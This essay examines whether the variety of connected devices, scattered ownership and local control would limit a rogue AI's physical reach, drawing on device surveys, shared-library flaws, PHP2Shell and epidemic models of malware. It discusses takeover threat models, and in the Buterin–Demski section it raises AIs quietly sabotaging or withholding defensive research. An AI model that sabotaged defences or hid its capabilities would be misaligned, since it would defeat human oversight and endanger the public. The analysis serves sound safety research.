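# Does device heterogeneity actually limit a rogue AI's physical reach?

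## What is the claim that mismatched devices would contain a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of the people responsible for it. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes an autonomous entity that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals", possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, describes a failure in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A rogue AI begins as software, so its physical reach (the real-world machines and processes that it could affect) depends on which machines it can get to and what they can do.

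There are billions of devices that a rogue AI might try to control, from thermostats and cameras to cars, pumps and turbines. They come from different makers, run different software and belong to different people, and many of them work without a network. Some people find this reassuring. They think a rogue AI might take control of a few kinds of device, but that these obstacles would keep it from controlling enough of them to matter.

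In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that software can act on the world only through machines. These machines differ in hardware, software and protocols, which is called device diversity, or heterogeneity. Knowing how to run one kind helps little with the next, the argument goes, so an AI that wants broad physical reach has to master each kind separately, and its work grows with the number of kinds.

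Few writers say outright that mismatched devices would contain a rogue AI. The claim is more often assumed than argued for, and the writers who come closest to stating it are mostly discussing other subjects.

The clearest statement comes from industrial security. Robert M. Lee (2024), in *Securing Operational Technology*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that industrial infrastructure twenty years earlier was "complex and heterogenous with little in common between two facilities", even within one industry. That made it harder and more expensive to build an attack that would work at more than one site. But Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, was talking about human attackers, and about the past. Plants have since moved to common software packages, protocols and designs because these save money, and in his view the old protection is going. He repeated the warning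 in July 2025, at a hearing that appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The World's First Digital Weapon* (2025): increasingly homogenous machinery had raised the potential consequences of a large-scale attack. The usual word for the condition he fears is monoculture, a population of machines that share the same software and so the same flaws. (How far diversity slows malware is a long-running dispute in computer security.)

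*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes the Internet of Things, meaning everyday connected objects, as "thousands of disconnected ecosystems" in which every vendor shipped its own software and devices used "mutually unintelligible dialects". Someone who believes that mismatched devices would contain a rogue AI could cite this description as support. But Morabito and Tatipamula consider the fragmentation a failure, and they argue that it has to end because robots and drones from different vendors will have to work together. So if the mismatch is a safeguard, vendors created it for commercial reasons and engineers are now trying to remove it.

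Some writers appeal to other kinds of variety or dispersal. Michael Vermeer of RAND, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. He came to think that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI would need four things to cause it, including control over key physical systems. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay against AI doom, appeals to variety in skills, and thinks the gains from specialisation make it extremely unlikely that a single AI agent could take control of the world. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, want designers to favour specialised robots over general ones, because a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. That protection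 comes from the robot's limited abilities, so it would hold even if every Roomba were identical.

### A thermostat and a pump

A thermostat in a flat has a temperature sensor, a switch for the boiler, and firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Over the home network it exchanges data with a vendor cloud, the servers its maker uses to update, monitor or command its devices. If an intruder hijacked the thermostat along with thousands of other devices and put them all under one operator's control, they would form a botnet. If the hijacking software spreads from device to device, its reproduction number (R) is the average number of further devices that one infected device infects. The outbreak grows if R is above one and dies out if it is below one. Tampering with the thermostat, one of its components or an update before it reached the flat would be a supply-chain compromise.

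At a waterworks, an industrial controller, or PLC, starts and stops a pump according to the level in a tank. A PLC is a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps, valves or turbines. Lee calls this kind of equipment operational technology, meaning the specialised computers and networks that interact with the physical world, as opposed to the office machines that handle the company's email and accounts.

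With either machine, an intruder may achieve one kind of success without the next. *Access* means getting into the device, *command* means getting it to obey, and *sustained effect* means keeping a physical process in the state the intruder wants. Somebody who can log in to the thermostat has access, and somebody who can make it fire the boiler has command. Keeping the flat at 30 degrees for a week is harder, because the tenant will open a window, turn the dial down or pull the thermostat off the wall. A sustained effect is harder still at the waterworks, where the pump is one part of a larger process and people watch the tank. Lee compares two Windows computers, one holding a bank's database and the other running the operators' screen at a nuclear plant. An adversary might get into both in much the same way, but theft then requires understanding the data, while a physical effect involves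 the physics of the plant. A count of hijacked cameras is therefore decent evidence about access but poor evidence that anybody could run a city's water supply.

The intuition also has some theoretical support when it comes to sustained effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that keeps running as circumstances change. It also takes what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever happens in the surroundings. In the paper's thermostat example, a heating system fails if it is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature only once a year. The paper adds that what counts is the variety a system actually exercises, which may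 be much less than it could in principle.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives Ashby's law as an inequality, which in words comes to

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

Here V is variety on a logarithmic scale, and K is buffering, the part of the disturbance that the system absorbs without any response. If 64 different disturbances (6 bits) meet a controller with 8 responses (3 bits) and there is no buffering, at least 3 bits get through, so there are at least 8 different outcomes instead of the one intended. Ashby's slogan was that "only variety can destroy variety". The containment argument treats a rogue AI as the controller and the quirks of each make of device as added disturbances, so the more kinds of device there are, the more responses the AI needs.

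The conclusion does not follow quite so directly, though. In their Principia Cybernetica entry, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn point out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings, is false in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poison in quite a complex environment. An AI therefore would not need a separate skill for every kind of device. If forty makes of thermostat all accept the same simple instruction from the same phone app, an AI using that app could ignore most of their differences.

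The law is also about holding a process steady, and an AI that only wanted things to stop working would not care which of the eight wrong outcomes it got. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. Device diversity should therefore protect better against an AI running the world's machines than against one breaking some of them.

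### Three protections in one

So far, "diversity" has meant three different things. Device diversity in the strict sense protects against a single flaw that would open every device to attack. Scattered ownership, where many separate parties in many places hold and run the devices, protects against a single operator who can command all of them. Local control is a device's ability to keep working, or to be operated by hand, without the network, and it protects against a distant party having final control over the device.

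Device diversity, scattered ownership and scattered control don't always occur together. A water company might have controllers from a dozen makers but run them all from one control room, so whoever commands that room commands every controller. A million households might each own the same thermostat with the same firmware, so ownership is scattered but the devices are identical. It is worse if the vendor's cloud can command all the thermostats, because then control is centralized even though ownership is not.

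Local control doesn't depend on devices being varied or separately managed. If the water company's pumps were identical and all run from one control room, a worker who could close a valve by hand would still provide some protection. Local control can also be missing when devices are varied and separately managed. For example, the electronic door locks on a street might all be different makes, bought by different families, and none might open when the internet is down.

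Local control helps only if whatever is in charge locally is sound. Vermeer and colleagues worry about future robots with enough computing power on board to carry out malicious instructions "with intelligent autonomy". Cutting the connection to such a robot would do little to stop it. None of the three protections blocks routes that need no break-in, such as persuading the people who run the machines.

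### Buterin's argument and the reply

The closest thing to a developed case for containment comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its bleaker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI will arrive, but he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they are.

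Much of the essay concerns defence against disease, but Buterin thinks the whole defence depends on three preconditions that apply directly to machines. Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, and they must not all be puppets of Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences and "zero them out immediately". It also must not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

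Buterin acknowledges that local security "could go both ways", since some police forces are centralised and others are not, and governments might get lazy and all depend on one contractor. On hacking, he discusses a scenario from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables almost every human ship at once and only ships without networked technology survive. Local control is the last line of defence in that scenario, and Buterin thinks people can do better. He expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favour defenders strongly. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs in the short term, but once such tools are openly available, developers will run them before release and find the bugs first. He also points to a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code in the best-secured software, and to better methods of isolating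 programs from one another. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in the field.

Buterin's argument depends very little on device diversity. He relies mainly on scattered authority and good code. He mentions differences between brands only once, in a passage of deliberate science fiction where a person who has moved into a robot body keeps a backup in a robot of "a different brand for redundancy". He also makes an exception for components that are not critical to security, where he expects firms to keep using their gains to add features or cut budgets, and bugs to persist. Good code might therefore protect a waterworks, but probably not a cheap thermostat.

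Kokotajlo posted the essay to the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), and the researcher Abram Demski raised two objections in the replies. One was that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, so ruling out particular methods proves little. This objection is hard to answer, but it would count equally against every argument that we are safe from a superintelligence, and it applies less to a less capable rogue AI.

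Demski's other, more serious objection is that AIs would be building the defensive technology in this scenario, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to build whatever would stop them, or build it badly. More AI companies would not necessarily help, he added, since all of them would be training on similar data with similar methods. This is a monoculture among the AIs that write the devices' software. If the same few AI systems write the firmware for forty thermostat makers, the products may differ in every way a buyer can see and still share a weakness.

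The thread did not settle the matter. Tom Davidson thought that an AI which held back on defensive research would risk discovery, because human experts might notice a good idea it had failed to suggest. Kokotajlo replied that nobody would agree on which omissions were suspicious. Kokotajlo also feared that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose, but six months seemed fine to Davidson because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Davidson's reason is probably the part of the exchange most relevant to devices, since it implies that a slow rollout would offer some protection even if the devices were all the same.

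### The world-sized robot

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, has for a decade described the same devices in a way that makes containment seem a much less natural conclusion. Schneier (2016), in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, compared the internet's sensors to eyes and ears, its actuators (the parts that move or switch things) to hands and feet, and the computing in between to a brain. He reasoned that something that senses, thinks and acts is a robot by the classical definition, so people were "building a world-sized robot" without realising it. Its owners might turn off small pieces, he wrote, but most of it would always be on.

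Schneier (2024), in *AI Needs to Be Both Trusted and Trustworthy*, returned to this picture after language models became available to do the thinking. He imagined a thermostat that negotiates with the power company, and a central cloud system that steers many driverless cars together. Such machines are separate units that "become a robot only in aggregate". The units can differ and still form one robot, just as a single brain uses both hands and eyes. Schneier's main concern is who controls the AI in the middle.

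His robot is a forecast of where integration leads, and it is more compatible than it seems with the thousands of disconnected ecosystems that Morabito and Tatipamula describe. The fragmentation they complain of is between ecosystems, and they also say that the intelligence behind most devices sat in centralised clouds. On that account, the world has many robots of very unequal size, each with its own brain. The number of different devices then matters less than how many separate brains there are and how many devices depend on the largest of them.

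## How different are connected devices from one another?

In December 2018, people in 15.5 million homes scanned their own networks with a tool from their antivirus software. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen et al., 2019) used the results to describe 83 million devices from about 14,300 makers. It was the first large-scale study of the devices on home networks. The figures are now eight years old, so they are best treated as a baseline.

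The tool came from Avast, a security company, and ran on Windows computers. It looked for other devices on the same network and checked them for easily guessed passwords and about 50 known flaws. The researchers used only scans that users had started by hand and agreed to share. Avast gave them totals by maker, region and type of device, with no records of individual homes. Software identified the type of each device, such as a television or printer, from how it responded on the network. In a test on 1,000 hand-labelled devices, it classified 92%, with 96% accuracy.

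The 83 million devices include ordinary computers and routers. The data covers only homes with at least one of each, so together they make up at least 31 million of the total.

The devices came from 14,300 makers, but 100 of those makers produced 90% of them. Those 100 averaged almost 750,000 devices each, compared with fewer than 600 each for the other 14,200. More than 4,000 makers turned up in only one home. Most of the variety therefore comes from makers so small that a rogue AI seeking broad reach could ignore them.

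How concentrated the makers were depended heavily on the type of device:

| Type of device | Where | Largest makers' share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants | World | Amazon and Google: 92% |
| Game consoles | North America | Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo: 89% |
| Home automation (thermostats, smart plugs, lights) | North America | Nest, Belkin, Philips and Ecobee: 84% |
| Televisions and streaming boxes | World | Top ten makers: 60% |
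| Surveillance cameras | World | Hikvision: 19% |
| Home routers | World | TP-Link: 15%, with about 4,800 makers in all |

A better summary than the number of makers is the *effective* number, a measure that ecologists use for species. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the makers' shares of the market, then

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If ten makers each have a tenth of the market, the effective number of makers is ten. In North America, Amazon had about two thirds of the voice assistants and Google had the rest, so the effective number was 1.8. The home-automation shares give about four, assuming many small makers split the remaining sixth of the market, and another thousand tiny makers would barely change that.

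### The same brand in different places

Device ownership varied widely by region. In North America, 71% of homes had at least one connected device other than a computer, phone or router, compared with fewer than 9% in South Asia. Televisions and streaming boxes were the most common type in seven of the eleven regions, but in South Asia more than half of the connected devices were surveillance cameras.

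Makers varied more across regions than device types did. Kumar and colleagues ranked the makers of each type of device by popularity in each region. They then compared the rankings using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Home automation scored 0.98, so mostly the same companies led wherever people bought these devices. Routers scored 0.01. The comparison included only makers that appeared in all eleven regions, so it leaves out the most local ones. Router rankings differed partly because internet providers often choose the router. Arris led in North America, probably because Comcast and other providers supply its routers to their customers. Two French companies, Sagemcom and Free, were among the three biggest makers of media devices in Western Europe and had 99% of their devices there.

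This diversity counts in favour of the containment argument. Someone who knew everything about North America's popular routers would still know little about which routers are popular in Africa, where Huawei led.

But knowing a device's brand is not enough to tell how well it is protected. TP-Link was the leading router maker in five regions. The settings page had an easily guessed password on 17% of its routers in North America, 24% in Western Europe and 49% in Eastern Europe. The study does not establish why the rates differ. Differences in models, internet providers' habits and owners could all contribute.

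Passwords also show that devices can share a weakness without sharing any code. When Kumar and colleagues tested an old file-transfer service that many devices still offered, they found the same default login on products from 571 makers, all of whom (or whose customers) had settled on the same convention. Many of the homes in the study were still protected by their position on the network. Only about 3% had devices that were visible from the wider internet, although more than half of those homes had a known flaw or a weak password.

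Kumar and colleagues acknowledge several biases in their data. Everyone in the sample had installed antivirus software, and nobody knows whether such people are more or less careful than others. They all used Windows, which may have skewed the sample towards some income groups. The tool also told people about the problems it found, so some may already have changed a password or returned a device, which would make their homes look safer than average. Avast was much more popular in Europe and South America than in North America, so the researchers mostly compared regions instead of treating the whole sample as globally representative.

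### Billions more devices

The number of connected devices has grown a lot since then. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, puts it at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, up 13% in a year. Enterprise connections made up 45% of that total, and a survey of homes misses almost all of them. Applying the 2018 maker shares to all these devices would be a mistake.

The total is also a poor guide to physical reach, because many of the devices can barely affect the physical world. Transforma Insights, another research firm, expects inventory management to be one of the two largest uses by 2035, particularly because of electronic shelf labels, the small screens that show prices in shops. Somebody who took over every shelf label in a country would disrupt its supermarkets but would not move any objects. Building automation is more worrying, since it can control heating, ventilation and doors. Transforma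 Insights expects more than 3 billion devices in that group, and about as many in building lighting.

Recent figures cover networks better than makers. Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT reached new heights in 2025* (2026) describes a "highly diverse" market, split into multiple ecosystems, with about 4.8 billion devices on cellular and low-power wide-area networks. But few companies carry the traffic. Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Berg Insight, which counted 4.2 billion cellular connections at the end of 2025. China Mobile had 1.48 billion of them. With China Telecom and China Unicom, it accounted for about 70% of the world total, and the ten largest operators had about 87%. By the formula above, the effective number of operators is about five.

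A mobile operator normally can't tell a pump or a car what to do, though it can cut off the connection. So these shares do not mean that three companies command 70% of the devices. They do mean that a very diverse set of machines can depend on a much less diverse set of services. (Vendor clouds raise the same problem more sharply.)

Device makers also tend to buy the connection hardware from other companies. A cellular module is a ready-made radio unit, with its own firmware, that goes inside a meter, a vehicle or a payment terminal. Two products from different brands may contain the same module. Manufacturers shipped 612 million cellular modules in 2025, about a third more than the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Cellular IoT growth continues in 2026 despite memory chip crunch* (2026).

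### Why a count of brands misleads

Up to this point, each brand has counted as one kind of device. This can be wrong in both directions.

A single brand may cover several unrelated kinds of firmware, so counting brands can make devices look more uniform than they are. Samsung's phones run Android and its televisions run Tizen, for example, so a flaw in the phones may well be absent from the televisions. Brands can also be hard to identify. Kumar and colleagues worked out a device's maker from the address on its network card, but some PlayStations had cards from the component makers Foxconn and AzureWave, so a single Sony product appeared in the data under three names.

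The error in the other direction matters more for the containment argument. Few companies write all the software in their devices. A smart thermostat maker typically buys a chip and uses the development kit that comes with it, a bundle of ready-written code for running that chip. The maker then adds an operating system and some libraries, which are pieces of code for common jobs such as exchanging data over a network. Its own engineers write the rest, including most of what the buyer sees. So thermostats from competing makers can contain the same library.

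Treck, a small American company, sold one such library. It handled TCP/IP, the rules that devices use to exchange data over the internet. In June 2020 the Israeli security firm JSOF disclosed 19 flaws in it and estimated that they affected hundreds of millions of devices. These ranged from printers to infusion pumps and industrial equipment, and their makers included HP, Intel, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation and Baxter. After Treck fixed the library, each maker still had to build the new version into its own firmware, and then the owners had to install it. The code was also difficult to trace, because a Japanese company that had once worked with Treck had been selling its own branch of the library.

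In August 2021 the security firms Forescout and JFrog disclosed 14 flaws in NicheStack, a library that does the same job as Treck's. About 200 manufacturers had used it, including some makers of industrial controllers. HCC Embedded, which owned NicheStack, issued patches. Treck and NicheStack were separate products, so a flaw in one did not imply a flaw in the other. Devices therefore had some diversity in their libraries, but far less than the hundreds of brand names would suggest.

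Very different machines from the same company can also share software. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the software that connects a robot to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, a task that doesn't depend on the shape of the robot's body. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send out updates.

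The Unitree case is a good illustration of why it matters which layer of a device one compares. Making a humanoid walk is a very different problem from making a robot dog walk, so diversity might still obstruct somebody who wanted to use both for physical work. It would give much less protection against getting into them. (Whether shared flaws let malware spread from device to device depends on further conditions.)

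### PHP2Shell

The largest recent test of a shared component involved websites more than household devices. PHP, a free programming language, powers about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains it, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that people soon called PHP2Shell.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed in place because nobody could turn them into an attack. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif did so with some help from AI. Many people, including Whittaker, expected a wave of mass hacks once the news was out, since the same two flaws in principle threatened more than two thirds of the web.

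The foundation spent months arranging for the biggest hosting companies to get the fixes before the public did. On the day of the release, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told customers of one large host that they did not need to do anything. Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held, whereas TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo and an emergency scramble. Both can be partly right, because a leak does less harm if the largest hosts already have the fix.

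Other operators protected themselves by going offline. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists sites ranging from Wikipedia to the Internet Archive, and banks in Japan also took services down. So a shared flaw can interrupt many services even if no intruder gets in.

The attacks themselves achieved much less than people had feared. The first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began shortly after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, as Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported. (The BSI is Germany's federal office for information security.)

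A week later, some attacks had succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, the devices that filter traffic in and out of a network, and believed that at least two belonged to an organisation with ties to the US government. These numbers are minimums, since firms can count only the intrusions they detect and careful intruders try to avoid detection. Still, they are tiny compared with 70% of the web. None of this involved an intruder operating machinery.

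Little came of PHP2Shell, partly because the flaws were hard to use. Early patching must also have helped, and Whittaker attributes the outcome partly to luck. Some evidence suggests that diversity helped too. Dozens of experts had said that most attacks would have to be customised for the target, and Greig's account of the firewall campaign fits that prediction. The systems around PHP varied, even though PHP itself was the same nearly everywhere. Nobody has worked out how much each factor contributed, so PHP2Shell is weak evidence for any one of them. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

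Scattered ownership left no single administrator for an intruder to capture, but it helped less than one might expect because nobody could repair all the servers at once. The biggest hosts could protect a great many websites at once because so many sites depended on so few companies. The rest of the web had to rely on many separate owners to act, and Whittaker expects patching to go on for some time because PHP is so decentralised and deeply embedded.

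Devices will probably take the longest to fix. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria pointed out on Substack that PHP also runs the settings pages of old home routers, network storage boxes and office appliances. He considered these low risk as long as they were not exposed to untrusted networks, and advised people to fix public websites first. But owners of these devices usually can't update PHP themselves and have to wait for new firmware from the maker, which may have stopped supporting the product years ago. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and notes that older versions will get no official fix. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports a related flaw that came to light in November, so one round of updates may not be enough.

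## When does diversity stop malware from spreading?

Security researchers debated software diversity on desktop computers long before smart thermostats became a concern. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and four colleagues (2003) warned that nearly all the world's computers ran Windows and so shared its flaws. Their publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had also warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

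Geer and his co-authors thought an attack on computers could threaten a whole society in only two ways. It could hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it could cascade, with each victim attacking others. They worried mainly about cascades. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had recently spread quickly through Windows computers because, they wrote, the worms "did not have to guess much" about the next target. A backup computer protects a hospital from a broken disk, but if it runs the same software as the main one, a worm that can get into one can get into both. Geer and his co-authors recommended using more than one kind of system, with no operating system running on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. They claimed that this limit would "moot monoculture risk".

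Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a short exchange in a security magazine. He mainly argued that diversity costs money. Firms standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a firm with several systems would have to write its own applications several times. He also used the biological analogy to defend standardisation. Living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic biochemistry because it works well, and he thought computers similarly combined varied antivirus software and firewalls with standard interfaces. He added that the risk of a design defect grounding one type of aircraft does not lead an airline to buy many types.

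Aucsmith was right about the cost, and the industrial plants Lee described standardised for the same reason. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) also came to accept much of this, writing that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff.

The airline comparison is weaker because an airline with one type of aircraft gets the savings and also bears the loss if the fleet is grounded, while the owner of a hijacked camera usually bears little of the harm it does to others. Communications of the ACM's *Risks of Monoculture* describes this as a tragedy of the commons: the internet as a whole would gain from diversity, but each buyer has reasons to choose what everyone else has. So the popularity of uniform machines is poor evidence that uniformity is safe.

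Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised a different objection in a debate with Geer (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). The Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic measurably affected the whole network. Charney said that if so few machines could do that, having two operating systems would make no difference, and the world would need millions of them.

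### How many kinds are enough?

A simple epidemic model helps here. Suppose that an infected device would infect R0 others, on average, if every device in the population were vulnerable. R0 depends on how many devices it contacts before somebody cleans it or switches it off. If only a share s of the population is vulnerable, the rest of those contacts are wasted, so

R = R0 × s

As before, an outbreak dies out if R is below one. Above one, it can grow until most of its contacts land on devices that already have the malware. Let z be the share of vulnerable devices that it eventually infects. By the end, the average device has received R × z infectious contacts. If these fall at random, the chance that a given device has received none is e^(−Rz), and the vulnerable devices that received none are the ones that escape. So

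z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In a hypothetical population of a million devices, R0 is 50 and five types of device each make up 1% of the population, or 10,000 devices. Each type has its own flaw, and malware that uses one of these flaws has an R of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. An outbreak that starts with one device would therefore infect an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 devices, including the first. Five such outbreaks, one in each type, would infect about ten devices.

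Suppose the five types share one flaw, perhaps because their makers all bought the same library. The vulnerable share is then 5%, so R is 2.5 and the equation gives a z of about 89%. The outbreak infects roughly 44,600 devices, or 4.5% of the population. There are as many flawed devices as before, from the same makers, but an infected device of one type can now infect the other four types.

With R0 still at 50, the outcome depends on the vulnerable share like this:

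| Vulnerable share of all devices | R | Infected share of vulnerable devices | Infected share of all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3% | 1.5 | 58% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 89% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly all | 50% |

Diversity stops an outbreak outright only if the vulnerable share is below 1/R0, which is 2% here. Above that share, diversity limits the outbreak to roughly the size of the vulnerable group. If all types are equally common and have separate flaws, every outbreak fades only if there are more than R0 types.

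By this standard, the rule that no operating system should exceed 50% would not have made monoculture risk moot. A worm with an R0 of 50 would still spread through half of the machines, although sparing the other half would help. Schneier conceded in 2010 that "two is little better than one". Charney's figure of millions looks too pessimistic if R0 is 50, since 51 equal types would be enough. But Slammer probably had a much higher R0. If it reached most of the machines it could infect, as fast outbreaks do in this model, then well under 1% of machines were vulnerable and R0 must have been over 100. Charney also argued that a small infected group can do a lot of damage to everyone else, which the model leaves out.

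Real markets have been far less diverse than this. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) uses market shares from June 2013 to calculate effective numbers of operating systems, and gets 1.4 for desktop computers and 3.3 for phones and tablets. Its formula gives rare types somewhat more weight than the one used above for makers. Diversity this low might limit the size of an outbreak but would rarely stop a fast one.

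Geer and colleagues pointed out that the Nimda worm could use any of five separate flaws. If similar malware could use one flaw in each of the five device types in the example, R would be 2.5 even though no two types shared a flaw. So s has to be the share of devices with at least one flaw the malware can use, which can be larger than the share with any single flaw.

### Clusters and locked doors

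The model assumes random mixing, meaning an infected device is equally likely to contact any other device. It also treats all vulnerable devices alike, allows each only one infection, and holds R0 constant during the outbreak. In *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics*, Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues (2014) note that malware in mobile networks spreads very unevenly, mainly because devices are unevenly distributed. Their model sorts devices into types, such as by operating system or neighbourhood, and gives every pair of types its own contact rate.

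Malware can spread where vulnerable devices are clustered, even if devices are diverse enough on average to stop it. Suppose that 1% of a country's devices have a flaw, but that bulk buying has raised the share to 40% in one block of flats. If each device has 50 contacts, half of them within the block, R there is at least 50 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10. The outbreak would spread through the block, even though the national average R is 0.5, low enough for an outbreak to fade. It might then die out elsewhere, unless it reached a similar block.

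Other departures from random mixing slow malware down. Few of the homes that Kumar and colleagues studied had a device visible from the wider internet, which makes infection from outside much harder. Schneier noted that the Storm worm reached between one and ten million of its more than a billion possible victims, and that machines with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and updates. This supports Aucsmith's earlier point about variety in defences. Even in an apparent monoculture, the share of machines that are vulnerable can be much smaller than the product's market share.

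### When one source reaches every device

The threshold disappears when a single source reaches every device directly. Eshghi and colleagues model two ways of distributing patches, the fixes that defenders send out. In the first, every device that receives a patch can pass it on, so the patch spreads much as malware does. In the second, a fixed group of machines sends out all the copies, so there is no chain of infection for diversity to break and R has no role.

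When malware comes from an update server, its reach depends on how many devices accept updates from that server. In the earlier example, one type of device made up 1% of a million, and malware that spread from device to device with an R of 0.5 infected two of them on average. If the maker's update server sent out the same malware, it could reach all 10,000. If one company's server updated all five types, it could reach 50,000, and the types wouldn't need to share a flaw because the server already supplies software for each of them.

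An update server is what *CyberInsecurity* calls a unique target. Geer and colleagues were not very worried about such targets, because a society can identify them and concentrate its defences there, and they believed advanced societies had largely done so. But they were thinking of targets such as air traffic control. A server that updates a few million thermostats may be just as much a single point of failure without being guarded like one.

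Direct distribution helps defenders too, since they can repair devices without waiting for a patch to spread. Patches that spread by themselves can do serious damage. The Welchia worm, released to counter the Blaster worm, destabilised important parts of the internet. Diversity hinders defenders either way, because a patch for one type of device may not work on another.

### Do different designs have different flaws?

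The five-type example assumed that separate designs would have separate flaws. Engineers who build safety-critical software have studied a version of this assumption for decades. They wanted to have several teams write the same program, run the versions together, and let a majority vote override any one team's mistake. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same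 input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times if the failures had been independent, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Later analysis traced most of these coincidences to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on the million inputs. The mistakes of the other 21 overlapped heavily, with 429 shared failures when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs they came from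 different agents. A common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is different when the points form an obtuse triangle.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and voting works well against an outlier like that. It worked much less well against the mistake that many programs shared, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. Voting is also a more forgiving setting than a population of devices, because two sound programs can outvote a faulty one, while a sound thermostat can't correct a hijacked one next door.

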